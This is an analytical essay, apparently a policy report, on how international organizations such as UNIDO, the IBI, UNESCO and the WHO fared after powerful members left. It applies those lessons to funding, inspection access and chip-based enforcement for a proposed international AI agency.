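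These governments had concluded, as the United States had in 1995, that they could spend the same money on development better elsewhere. None was punishing UNIDO for a vote on Israel or for an official's nationality. Their reasoning is harder for an organization to answer than a political complaint. UNIDO could show that it had cut costs, but it still had to persuade each new government that helping industry in poor countries required a separate agency.

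UNIDO survived because it had other sources of money. Most developing countries remained members, as did Germany and Japan, and others paid it to carry out projects. Many of these projects helped factories stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, requires and an international fund supports. The fund needed someone to do this work, regardless of what the American and British governments thought of UNIDO. Control of the organization also shifted. In 2013, the year after Britain left, the members chose Li Yong, a former Chinese vice-minister of finance, as Director-General.

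### The IBI, the body that closed

The Rome-based IBI advised governments on computing, which makes it the closest of the four bodies in subject to an AI agency. Its records lay forgotten in a cellar at UNESCO until 2010, when the chief archivist and Julia Pohle, a doctoral researcher, found them. Pohle used them in *Information for All?* (2016) to reconstruct what had gone wrong.

UNESCO had proposed an international computing centre in 1951, when few countries could hope to own a computer. Finding enough members took ten years. The United States and Britain were building their own research centres and saw no benefit in sharing one, while many poorer countries could not afford the extra dues. When the centre started work in 1964, it had little money and attracted little interest. Between 1969 and 1974 it reorganized, took the name IBI and turned from computing itself to the effect of computers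 on society and development.

The new IBI trained specialists, sent advisers to governments and organized conferences on data that crosses borders. IBI (1985) described itself as the only intergovernmental organization specialized in informatics, which it used to mean computing and its social effects. It warned that countries that neglected informatics might one day lose the power to make their own decisions, and argued that governments, especially in developing countries, needed an institution like the IBI to work out common policies. Much of this could appear in a proposal for an AI agency today.

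By the early 1980s the IBI had more than forty members, but the only industrialized ones were France, Italy and Spain, which paid nearly 90% of its budget. No other rich country ever joined.

The Director-General, Fermín Bernasconi, did not try very hard to attract one. He wanted the IBI to lead developing countries against Western dominance of the computer industry and called for a "New International Informatics Order". A 1981 declaration calling for this got twelve signatures. The United States, whose companies dominated the industry, would deal with the IBI only through UNESCO. The United States was already attacking UNESCO for its debates on world news, and UNESCO did not want a second quarrel.

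In 1983 the IBI changed course and started a programme to match the needs of poorer countries with technology from richer ones. By then UNESCO was planning its own computing programme. In 1984 it set up a committee under the French scientist André Danzin to prepare the programme, and the same year France gave notice that it would leave the IBI. Pohle does not think the timing was a coincidence. Spain and Italy followed France out of the IBI and gave large sums to the UNESCO programme, which began in 1986.

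UNESCO's officials knew that the new programme would compete with the IBI, although officially it was a complement. UNESCO paid for the programme out of its regular budget, while IBI members had to pay a separate contribution. A government that belonged to both organizations could therefore leave the IBI, save that contribution and keep its access to international work on computing.

Some of the developing countries could not pay what they owed either. The members decided in 1987 to dissolve the IBI, and it closed in April 1988 with 108 employees and debts of $20 million. UNESCO refused to take on the employees or the debts, and it took over only the tasks that its own programme did not already cover.

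Three things plausibly contributed to the IBI's failure. It relied on three countries for funding, its politics put off any rich country that might have become a fourth funder, and UNESCO offered the three a cheaper way to do similar work. UNESCO's offer seems to have set off the collapse, since France had put up with the other two problems for years and left when the alternative appeared. American pressure is a weaker explanation because the United States was never a member and had no dues to withhold.

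### Needing the work and needing the organization

The United States needed nuclear inspections, which in 1982 only the IAEA could carry out in most of the world, and it stayed away from the agency for five months. It saw no need for UNIDO, and no administration of either party has rejoined in thirty years. It needed the ILO, but less urgently. The government could manage for two years without an international body for labour standards, but American unions and employers still wanted one that worked as they thought it should.

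France complicates this contrast because it was still interested in international work on computing but no longer needed the IBI for it. A French scientist was helping to design the new programme at UNESCO. Computing mattered far more in 1988 than in 1964, but the IBI, the only intergovernmental organization devoted to it, still closed. An organization may therefore be in danger even when its subject is becoming more important, if another body can take the subject over.

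A country's support for an organization also depends on what its current government believes it needs. Many American health experts thought their country needed the WHO's warnings of epidemics, but the administration that withdrew from the organization in 2026 thought it could arrange its own. The IAEA was safer because the American need for it was written into export law, which officials had to follow whatever they thought of the agency.

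The size of the loss also mattered. When a member that pays a quarter of the budget leaves, the others can restore the budget by each paying a third more. The remaining members of the ILO and UNIDO did not do this, but both organizations could carry on with roughly three-quarters of their former income and ask for donations to reduce the cuts. After France, Italy and Spain left the IBI, the remaining members would have had to pay about ten times their previous dues to keep it the same size, and some were already failing to pay what they owed.

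## What usually happens to an organization after a powerful member leaves

Most organizations survive losing a powerful member. In the main statistical test of the question, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found 51 organizations that had lost one, and recorded only five, including the IBI, as dying afterwards. Their study supports the conclusion that such an exit seldom kills an organization quickly. They also conclude that it can help an organization survive, but they have too few cases to show that.

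### How the study works

A study of 532 intergovernmental organizations from 1909 to 2014 found that 136, about a quarter, died. Each organization had at least three member states, a permanent secretariat and a plenary meeting at least once every ten years, and the study counted it as dead if it lost any of these features.

An organization did not count as dead if another body replaced or absorbed it, as the World Trade Organization replaced the GATT in 1995. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) lists 200 terminations among almost the same organizations, so about 60 of them had probably passed their work to a successor.

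The study dated each withdrawal by the year the state announced it, because that is when the other members learn that they will have to manage without that state. It counted a state as powerful if its economy was in the top fifth of the organization's membership or among the three largest, so a fairly poor country can qualify in a small regional body. By this definition, it found 100 exits by powerful states. It did not measure how much of the budget the leaver had paid, so its results do not distinguish between losing 5% of the money and losing 90%.

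They analysed the data with a survival model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Each time an organization died, the model compared it with others that still existed at the same age. A positive coefficient for withdrawal means that the organizations that died were more likely to have lost a member the year before, and a coefficient of zero means that withdrawal made no difference. Raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the coefficient gives the risk of death as a multiple of the normal risk. The model also accounted for each organization's size, region and purpose, and for the two world wars.

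### Ordinary exits and exits by founders

The ranges in this table follow from the standard errors that the authors published.

| Who left | Coefficient | Risk of death the next year, compared with normal | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member | 0.455 | 1.6 times | 0.4 to 6.4 times |
| A founding member | 1.664 | 5.3 times | 1.4 to 20 times |
| A powerful member | −36.989 | Practically zero | Not meaningful |

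Withdrawals in general had no statistically significant effect on an organization's risk of dying. This does not show that they are harmless, because the uncertainty range includes both a much lower risk and one six times as high. Organizations died in only 0.7% of the years in which they could have. At that rate, only about two of the 252 cases in which an organization lost one or more members in a year would be followed by a death the next year, which is too few to estimate the effect precisely.

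Several members leaving at once did not clearly raise the risk either. The Central European Free Trade Agreement lost most of its members in 2004, when they joined the European Union, and then recruited six new ones. But an earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, reported that an organization that lost a third of its members was about three times as likely to die.

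The draft included CENTO, a Cold War alliance that lost three members in 1979, leaving only Britain. The final study dropped CENTO and one other tiny group because an organization with fewer than three members has by definition ceased to exist. Dropping them was right, and it probably explains much of the change.

A founding member's exit did raise an organization's risk of death, to about five times the normal level. The authors suggest this is because founders give an organization legitimacy and know what it was meant to do. But their examples fit at least as well with another explanation, that founders leave organizations that are already failing. Members of OCAM, a group of former French colonies, had been arguing for years about its purpose and its relations with France when three founders left in 1974, and the organization died in 1985. Founding members also left the Warsaw Pact, the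 Soviet-led military alliance, but the end of the Cold War caused both their exits and its collapse.

The founder result also rests on very few deaths. There were 74 exits by founders. At the normal rate, one would expect about half a death in the years after those exits, and five times that is still fewer than three. The result is no longer significant when exits are dated by the year they took effect instead of the year they were announced. The paper suggests that the other members may have adapted by then. With so few deaths, it is just as likely that shifting one or two of them by a year is enough to remove the effect.

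### Why −36.989 does not measure a benefit

Taken literally, the coefficient for powerful members means that when one leaves, the organization's risk of ceasing to exist in the following year falls to about one ten-quadrillionth of normal, an effect no real event could have.

A survival model produces a number like this when no organization in a group died. If none died in the year after a powerful member left, a risk of one-tenth of normal fits the data well, one-hundredth fits slightly better, and one-millionth better still. The software keeps lowering the coefficient until the fit stops improving measurably, so the final value is arbitrary. The small standard error, which makes the coefficient look highly significant, is meaningless too.

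The final study does not give the number of deaths in that year, but the draft supports this reading. It reports a similarly extreme coefficient for exits by eight regional powers, including Brazil, Germany and the United States. It explains that no organization had died in the year of such an exit and only two had died later, "giving rise to the strong effect estimate".

If exits made no difference and the normal death rate were 0.7% a year, 100 exits would be followed by an average of 0.7 deaths within a year, and the probability of seeing none would be about 50%. If such exits tripled the risk, that probability would still be about 12%. Finding no deaths is therefore evidence against a very large and immediate danger, but it cannot rule out a moderate one.

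A year is also too short to judge the effect of losing a major funder. The IBI closed four years after France gave notice. The International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that mined aluminium ore, died six years after Australia, which produced 30% of the world's bauxite, announced its exit. In a model that measures survival one year after an exit, both organizations count as having survived. The paper reports mostly similar results for longer periods, which is some reassurance, but those tests relied on the same handful of deaths.

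### The organizations that died, and two that are missing

The five recorded deaths were the IBI, OCAM and three commodity organizations, for bauxite, tin and jute. Governments had created many commodity organizations to control supply or prices, but lost interest as they came to favour free markets. That loss of interest explains both why members left and why the organizations died.

According to the paper, 44 of the 51 organizations survived and five died, which leaves two unaccounted for. A footnote says that the dataset gives a year of death for the International Tin Council and the International Road Transport Union but has no data for their final years, so they may have dropped out of both counts.

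If so, another of the paper's findings needs correcting. The paper reports that the United States withdrew from 12 organizations between 1919 and 2011 and that none of them died, but it also lists the American exit from the Tin Council in 1982 among the cases that ended in death. The United States and Brazil had declined to sign a new tin agreement, the Council failed to stop the price from collapsing in 1985, and it died in 1990. The paper attributes the death more to the tin market than to the exits, which seems fair, but the finding should probably still be that one organization died, mainly for other reasons.

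### Which organizations powerful states leave

Powerful states do not leave organizations at random, so even a perfect count would not show what happens when an average organization loses its main funder. Researchers call this a selection effect.

One reason is that a state that gets what it wants usually stays. In 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. The members agreed to terms that lowered American costs, and the United States cancelled its withdrawal. The study leaves out cases like this because it covers only completed exits. The organizations that lose a powerful member are therefore often ones whose other members preferred losing it to giving in, and those members may have been unusually willing to carry on without it.

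In their 2026 policy brief, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe the typical leaver as an outlier whose preferences have moved away from those of the other members. They also find that countries are more likely to leave when their power is declining. Despite recent examples, nationalist or populist governments do not leave more often than others. If only the leaver is unhappy, we can infer little from its departure about whether the organization is sound.

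Powerful states also tend to stay in the organizations that are most useful to them. The January 2026 list of organizations the United States would leave did not include the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes, or the UN itself, where it has a veto. Neither has ever operated without the United States, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen if it left.

Age also distorts the simple count, because an organization that lasts a century has far more time to lose a powerful member than one that fails after five years. About 10% of the organizations that lost a powerful member died, compared with about 25% of all organizations, which makes these exits look protective. Unlike the count of 51, the survival model corrects for age by comparing organizations of the same age.

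### Survival with little to do

In this research, an organization counts as surviving even if it loses half its staff, or if it does nothing for nine years and then holds a meeting.

Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, applied a higher standard to international economic organizations from 1950 on. An organization was alive if it met at least once a year and made some progress towards its goals. A "zombie" kept its offices and held fairly regular meetings but achieved little. A dead one had stopped meeting, even if it still existed on paper. Gray classed about 52% as alive, 38% as zombies and 10% as dead, so about two in five of the surviving organizations were achieving little.

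A count of surviving organizations can include dormant ones. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic organization, went dormant within months of its founding in 1988, stopped meeting in 1994 and did not hold another full meeting until 2012, but the standard dataset records it as existing throughout.

Many of Gray's organizations are regional trade bodies that never did much, so the 38% does not apply directly to UNESCO or the WHO. Inactivity can also be useful. In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) argues that an organization that keeps meeting during a lean period preserves its legal authority and its memory of how things work, and can become active again when governments want it to. This is an advantage over closing, but it does not help people who need the organization's work in the meantime.

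Gray attributes much of the difference between living organizations and zombies to their staff, especially whether the secretariat can attract capable people and make its own decisions. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied 150 organizations and found that only the size of the secretariat clearly predicted death. Since 1945, organizations with more than 50 staff have had about one-ninth the yearly risk of death of smaller ones. Debre and Dijkstra found no clear effect from wars, economic decline, the balance of power among members or the wording of founding treaties, including clauses that made a treaty easier to amend or leave.

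The staff of a large secretariat can look for new donors, propose reforms and lobby governments. But governments also give more staff to organizations they value, and would keep those organizations alive anyway. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this problem without claiming to solve it. Their data may also exaggerate the effect of staff size, because exact staff numbers were missing mostly for organizations that had failed, and Debre and Dijkstra classed an organization as small if they found no sign of a sizeable staff. Passing their threshold of 50 staff also doesn't guarantee survival, since the IBI had 108 employees when it closed.

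Age also helped organizations survive. They were most likely to die in their first few decades, and half of those in the sample lasted about 65 years or more. The UN agencies that have lost American money since 2025 are large, and most are past that age.

### Threats, returns and followers

States threaten to leave international organizations far more often than they leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that states carry out only about 10% of these threats. They counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. According to Good Authority, a political science website, these withdrawals involved 127 countries but only 90 organizations, or 17% of the total. Using data updated to 2026, the site reported no rise in withdrawals over the past 10 to 15 years.

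The 90% figure covers threats of every kind, including remarks by politicians, so it should not reassure an organization that has received formal notice of withdrawal. Since 1975 the United States has given such notice to the ILO, UNESCO, UNIDO, the WHO and the climate convention, some of them more than once. It has taken back only its 2020 notice to the WHO.

About half of the states that leave an organization later return. The share was 40% in the 2024 study and slightly over half in parts of the 2026 brief. For powerful states, it was 49%. The United States rejoined six of the 12 organizations it left.

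| Organization | US gave notice | US returned |
|---|---|---|
| International Council for the Exploration of the Sea | 1919 | 1971 |
| INTERPOL | 1950 | 1958 |
| ILO | 1975 | 1980 |
| UNESCO | 1983 | 2003 |
| International Coffee Organization | 1993 | 2005 |
| International Exhibitions Bureau | 2001 | 2017 |

The median gap between notice and return was 14 years, longer than almost any organization could live on its savings.

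In one study, organizations were less likely to cease to exist if the member that left came back, and possibly more likely to if it did not. This does not show that a return saves an organization, because a state cannot rejoin one that no longer exists. Some organizations also regained a member without changing anything. South Africa left the International Organization for Migration during apartheid, after the other members had excluded it from meetings, and returned in 1997 because South Africa itself had changed.

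Leaving probably harms a country too little to bring it back quickly. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, a chapter in von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's 2025 book, reports that investors trust a country less after it leaves, other states become less willing to sign treaties with it, and it has less chance of winning a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The last penalty does not apply to the United States, which has a permanent seat. The chapter found only limited material losses, at least from leaving economic organizations.

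Most exits do not lead to others, but an exit by an economically or politically powerful state makes further exits more likely. By 2017, eight countries had followed Britain out of UNIDO. Some may have left because Britain did, or all nine may have reached the same low opinion of UNIDO. The research cannot fully separate the two explanations, but the difference hardly mattered for UNIDO's budget.

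A painful exit can instead discourage other members from leaving, as Britain's long and costly departure from the European Union seems to have done. Leaving a technical agency is not nearly as slow or expensive, so the fear of a painful exit probably protects few organizations.

### Thirteen cases compared

In some of these cases the payer left the organization, and in others it stayed and stopped paying.

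| Case | Money lost | Notice | Who filled the gap | Work lost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN peacekeeping, Soviet Union and France, 1960–1965 | Assessed; about $70 million in debts | None; both stayed | Buyers of UN bonds, and countries waiting to be repaid for their troops | Most decisions of one General Assembly session | Never left |
| ILO, US, 1977 | Assessed; 25% | Two years, served | Thirty donors, for about a sixth of the loss | 110 posts, a publication on labour laws, some regional services | 1980 |
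| IAEA, US, 1982 | Assessed; about a quarter | None; suspended payment | Nobody needed to in five months | Little; inspections continued | 1983 |
| UNESCO, US, 1984 | Assessed; a quarter | One year, served | No payer of similar size | Staff, with the deepest cuts after 1999 | 2003 |
| IBI, France, Spain and Italy, from 1984 | Assessed; nearly 90% | France gave notice | Nobody | All, though UNESCO took over some tasks | None; closed in 1988 |
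| UN and seven agencies, US, 1985–1989 | Assessed; $440 million unpaid | None; stayed | Mainly reserves and old surpluses | Slower work, vacant posts | Never left; later repaid part |
| UNIDO, US, 1996 | Assessed; about a quarter | Served | Denmark and Switzerland, in part | Staff | None |
| UNESCO, US, 2011 | Assessed; 22% | None; automatic cutoff | Emergency fund, for about 40% of the cuts | Travel, consultants, more than 300 posts left vacant | Left in 2018, returned in 2023 |
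| UN regular budget, US, 2025–2026 | Assessed; 22% | None; stayed | Reserves | More than 3,000 posts, half the capacity of some human rights inquiries | Never left; paid $885 million in 2026 |
| WHO, US, 2025 | 22% of assessed contributions, and a larger voluntary sum | One year, but payment stopped at once | Other members, for a small part | A quarter of the staff, some emergency work | Not so far |
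| IPCC, US, 2025 | Voluntary; 30% of all past gifts | None required | Savings | Technical staff supplied by NASA | Not so far |
| Climate convention, US, from 2025 | Assessed; about 22% of the core budget | Ends in February 2027; 2025 dues unpaid | American donors promised to pay | The US emissions report | Has not yet left |
| UNESCO, US, 2025–2026 | Assessed; 22%, or 8% of all income | Ends on 31 December 2026 | One-off transfers of $31 million | Over half of the ocean commission's non-staff spending, if the 2026 dues stay unpaid | Leaves this month |

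The remaining members did not agree to pay the whole missing share in any of these cases. Outside donors came closest to covering the gap at the climate secretariat, where the sum was small. Elsewhere the organizations used their savings, froze hiring and did less. The larger ones survived by shrinking, so counting only the organizations that closed misses most of the damage.

A notice period helped an organization only if the departing member kept paying during it. The WHO had a year's notice but was hardly better off than UNESCO in 2011, which had none.

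Losing assessed contributions weakened the whole organization, while losing voluntary contributions hurt particular programmes. The WHO lost both at once.

The quickest returns were to the IAEA and the ILO. Each followed a change that the organization or its members could make without giving up the organization's main work. UNIDO also reformed, but the United States no longer wanted what it offered.

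These cases are a poor guide to how often organizations close, because most are well-known disputes involving the United States and large UN bodies. The outcomes of the recent cases are also not yet known. The WHO has been without American money for less than two years, and the IBI, which later closed, was still open at the same point after France gave notice.

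## What an AI agency would lose if its largest funder left

The organizations in these cases mostly lost money. An international AI agency could also lose access to most of the computers that train and run advanced AI, which would be harder to replace. The United States has most of those computers and would probably be the agency's largest funder. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters, and China about 15%.

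If an AI agency copied the UN's current scale of assessments, the United States would owe 22% of the agency's budget and China 20%, so losing either would do similar financial damage. But if the United States left, the agency would lose about five times as much of the technology it was meant to oversee as it would if China left.

### The proposals

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies. The first is a scientific panel modelled on the IPCC. The second would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps check that they do. The third would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, and the fourth would bring researchers together to work on safety. Several of the authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, two of the companies such bodies would oversee.

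*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would eventually inspect the largest data centres. Its inspectors might, for example, pick chips at random and check that nobody had tampered with their monitoring features. Belfield contrasts this with a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for a body that would certify countries' rules instead of inspecting companies and buildings. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies could develop the most advanced AI together, in partnership with companies.

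These proposals include few details about funding. Ho and colleagues name no funder for the panel or the standards body, though they suggest that member states and development programmes could pool money for the access scheme. Belfield sets no budget or dues for the inspectorate. Neither paper explains how the panel, the standards body or the inspectorate would cope if a major power left.

Both papers pay more attention to getting countries to join. Ho and colleagues suggest that members could refuse to import AI from countries the agency had not certified, much as states close their airspace to flights from countries that the UN's aviation agency has not certified. Belfield would back the inspectorate with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would not sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries outside the system. A country that left would therefore lose its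 supply of new chips, which is a strong threat against most countries but a weak one against the United States, one of the main suppliers.

### What exists in late 2026

The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. The General Assembly created it without a vote in August 2025, together with a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and researchers discuss policy. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue covers military AI.

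The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel and the Dialogue no new money and requires the Secretary-General to support both "within existing resources and mandates". Governments, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which must be public. A UN report on building AI skills in developing countries also covers only voluntary financing, including a proposed Global Fund on AI.

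The United States openly turned against the panel in February 2026, when it demanded a vote on appointing the members. It lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer quoted an American statement that the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

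Despite American opposition, the panel published its first report on 1 July, less than five months after the vote, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The members presented the report the following week at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The next Dialogue is due in New York in 2027.

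The United States cannot leave the panel, because governments are not members of it. But the panel relies on "existing resources", meaning the staff of a UN Secretariat that has cut more than 3,000 posts, so the United States can still weaken the panel by withholding money from the UN's regular budget. The General Assembly may also reconsider the panel's mandate during the session that opens in September 2027, where the United States will have one vote out of 193, or none if it has lost its vote because of its debt to the UN.

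Private gifts could help, but some of the most likely donors have a stake in the industry. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed. Four of the panel's 40 members also have their main jobs at big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

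National AI safety institutes test advanced models for their governments. Belfield records that in 2024 ten countries, including the United States and Britain, agreed with the European Union to form an international network of these institutes. China was not among them. Belfield expected the institutes to share information, run tests together and agree on methods that could later become international standards. If the American institute left, the others would keep their funding, because each belongs to its own government, but they would lose their partner in the country where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters.

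The United States and China deal with each other directly on AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a new dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "superintelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November, before a summit in Shenzhen, that the two governments plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models and to warn each other of serious incidents through a direct channel. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when the two presidents agreed on the channel in September, Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. An arrangement like this needs very little money, but either government can end it at any time.

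Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
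- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third aim comes closest to inspection, but the announcement does not propose a new agency or a budget for one. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, says Britain will have to overcome American reservations and accommodate Chinese ambitions. The United States and China might sign the general principles and still refuse to let foreign experts check their developers.

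### Money

Money would usually be the easiest loss to replace. The IPCC, which reviews existing research, has a budget of about $9 million a year, so a similar panel for AI would probably be cheap. An inspectorate would cost more, but it might have few companies to inspect, since Belfield thinks international rules could concentrate on the five to ten largest. If the United States had paid 22% of the budget, the other members could restore it by each paying 28% more. Members of the UN, UNESCO and the WHO have not been willing to do this. If an AI agency's members were also unwilling, the agency could shrink, as those organizations did.

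Few groups of governments could fund a joint project to build advanced AI without the United States. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest training run possible by 2030 would take hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment. A joint project for safety research would cost far less, though it would still need computers, as well as models to study.

### Access to companies and data centres

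Inspectors normally need a country's consent to enter its facilities. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases that show why it matters which country leaves.

Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces. Russia stopped the inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. Both countries said they would still respect the treaty's limits on weapons, but neither could properly check that the other was doing so. The inspections ended because Russia would not let the inspectors in, not because of a lack of money.

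In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran. The IAEA kept inspecting Iranian sites because Iran still allowed it. Iran also kept to the deal's limits at first. But the American exit had removed much of Iran's reason to comply, and Iran began to breach the limits as the United States tightened sanctions.

If the United States left an AI inspectorate, the result would be much closer to New START than to the American walkout from the IAEA in 1982. The IAEA could keep working then because the nuclear plants it most needed to check were in other countries. An AI agency's largest funder would also be the main country it needed to inspect. The agency might still collect dues from other members and keep its trained staff, yet be unable to inspect anything in the country that matters most.

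The United States could also deny access without leaving. It rejected a plan for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared the plan would expose companies' trade secrets. It could likewise stay in an AI agency and pay its full share but refuse to open its data centres to the agency, a loss that would not appear in the agency's accounts.

Some information would still be available from outside. Belfield points out that the largest data centres are huge and use as much power as a city, so other governments could find them by satellite, as the United States and the Soviet Union found each other's missiles. But a satellite picture does not show which model a company is training or how that model performed in safety tests. Belfield also describes ways to monitor chips remotely without revealing what they are computing, but the chips' owners would have to cooperate.

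Companies might choose to cooperate even if their government did not. The British government has asked AI companies to work with its AI Security Institute, and an international agency could make the same request. American companies also have data centres abroad, where the host government could let inspectors in. Both options are limited, because only about a tenth of the world's AI cluster capacity is outside the United States and China, and the US government could order its companies to stop cooperating.

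### Staff and secret information

The IPCC lost a technical support team because NASA had employed its staff. An AI agency that borrowed experts from the American government would run the same risk. American scientists could still apply for jobs as individuals, just as they have worked on IPCC reports through other channels, but they could not bring government secrets with them.

Those secrets matter most for tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Governments have to explain what they fear in some detail before another country can test for it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear policy for AI. One of them found that countries could share complex nuclear safety technology only if they trusted each other, because each country risked exposing sensitive information.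 A government that had just left an agency would be unlikely to trust it with such information.

Britain could replace some of the expertise. It has offered other countries the skills of its AI Security Institute and recently budgeted another £500 million for a group of programmes that includes testing advanced AI. British expertise would help an agency run its own tests, but it would not replace what American intelligence agencies know.

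### Computing power and models

A joint research project that relied on American computers and models would be in trouble if the United States left. Ho and colleagues warn that a safety project might struggle to get enough access to advanced models even with broad international support. American companies would have one more reason to refuse access after a US departure.

Researchers could carry on with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Gomes gives the example of DeepSeek R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 despite American restrictions on selling it chips. Nobody can take back a model once others have downloaded it. But safety researchers most need to study the newest systems, and their developers often keep them private.

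### Chips as a means of enforcement

Belfield's plan relies on the AI chip supply chain being concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. AI chips improve so quickly that a stockpile does not stay competitive for long. A country that lost its certification could keep the chips it had but would soon fall behind.

Without the United States, the other four could in theory still enforce the agreement, since each controls some of the steps. But Belfield says they joined the existing American export controls partly because of their alliances with Washington. They would be unlikely to punish the United States by refusing to supply American companies, and without American backing they might not punish anyone else either.

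China's exit would do less damage here, because China mainly buys these chips, and the United States already restricts what it can buy. Some chips still get past the restrictions. Gomes cites an American case against a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips. Even so, the agency would have some leverage over China that it would not have over the United States.

### Legitimacy

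The 117 governments that approved the UN panel's members gave it a broad mandate despite the American vote. An inspectorate would have more trouble keeping its legitimacy, because it would limit what countries can do. A government that had opened its data centres to inspectors could reasonably ask why it should keep doing so if the country with three-quarters of the computing power refused.

The opposite danger is an agency that appears to serve American interests. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. One of the studies Hatz reviews concludes that Moscow saw it as an attempt to lock in American nuclear dominance. China could say the same of an AI agency made up of American allies, especially one that used chip exports to enforce its rules.

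### Which loss would stop which kind of work

| Function | Loss that would stop it | What could continue without the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Probably none of these | Yearly reports based on published research |
| Standards and certification | Any means of getting companies to comply | Rules for companies that want to sell in member countries |
| Inspection | Access to data centres | Checks covering up to a quarter of the world's AI cluster capacity, if China stayed |
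| Joint safety research | Access to advanced models | Work on open-weight models |
| Joint development of advanced AI | Money and computing power | Smaller projects |

The panel is the safest of these because it mainly needs experts and published papers. An American exit would still hurt it if companies or the government stopped sharing unpublished results. The United States also has fewer ways to obstruct the UN's AI panel than the IPCC, whose member governments must agree on its budget and approve its reports by consensus. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments meant the AI panel to work free of undue influence from states, companies and the UN itself.

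### If China left instead

If China left, an inspectorate could still cover up to 85% of the world's AI cluster capacity, provided the United States admitted its inspectors. It would need to replace almost as much money as if the United States left, but it could do far more of its work.

China's exit could still indirectly cause the agency to collapse. Belfield writes that democratic countries should not be held back by safeguards that others ignore. If China had left, American companies would surely use this argument against inspections at home, and it might persuade an American government to leave too. Belfield thinks the agency is more likely to consist of American allies without China from the start, because of the rivalry between the United States and China, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and fear of Chinese spying.

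If the United States left and China stayed, China would pay about 26% of the remaining dues and become the largest payer, as it has at the WHO. This would strengthen the American complaint about authoritarian influence and could make it harder for a later president to rejoin. If both countries left, the agency would lose 42% of its dues and about nine-tenths of the computing power it was meant to monitor.

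### What the survival evidence adds

The 2024 survival study offers little guidance on whether the agency would survive a US exit. In the study, organizations were more likely to close after a founder left and less likely to close after a powerful member left, and the United States would probably be both a founder and the richest member. The lower risk is a statistical artefact, so it does not offset the higher one. But even if the estimate for founders is correct, the agency would have only about a 4% risk of closing in the year after a founder left.

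The agency would therefore probably still exist a year later, though it would be less secure than the UN or the WHO because young and small organizations close more often. The same reasoning applies to China, which would also be a powerful member and perhaps a founder. But the main danger to an inspectorate is losing access to the sites it inspects, which the study does not measure. The agency would count as having survived even if its inspectors never entered an American data centre again.

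### Whether an agency without the leading power is worth having

Ho and colleagues say it may be important for international rules to cover every country, particularly those whose companies build the most advanced AI. Without the United States, an agency could restrain only companies that were behind, and its members would bear the burden of the rules while American companies ignored them. An agency with many members but no access to the main developer could also give the public a false sense of safety, as the Biological Weapons Convention did. The Soviet Union signed that treaty, which had no inspections, and ran a secret weapons programme that defectors later exposed.

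The other view is that an agency that only some countries join can still influence the rest. Ho and colleagues note that many states follow the rules of the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, without being full members, because they think the rules serve their own interests. Large companies may also prefer to pass one set of tests instead of a dozen national ones. If the members were large enough markets, American companies would have to meet the agency's standards to sell there, even if their own government objected. The United States could retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it threatened tariffs over shipping emissions.

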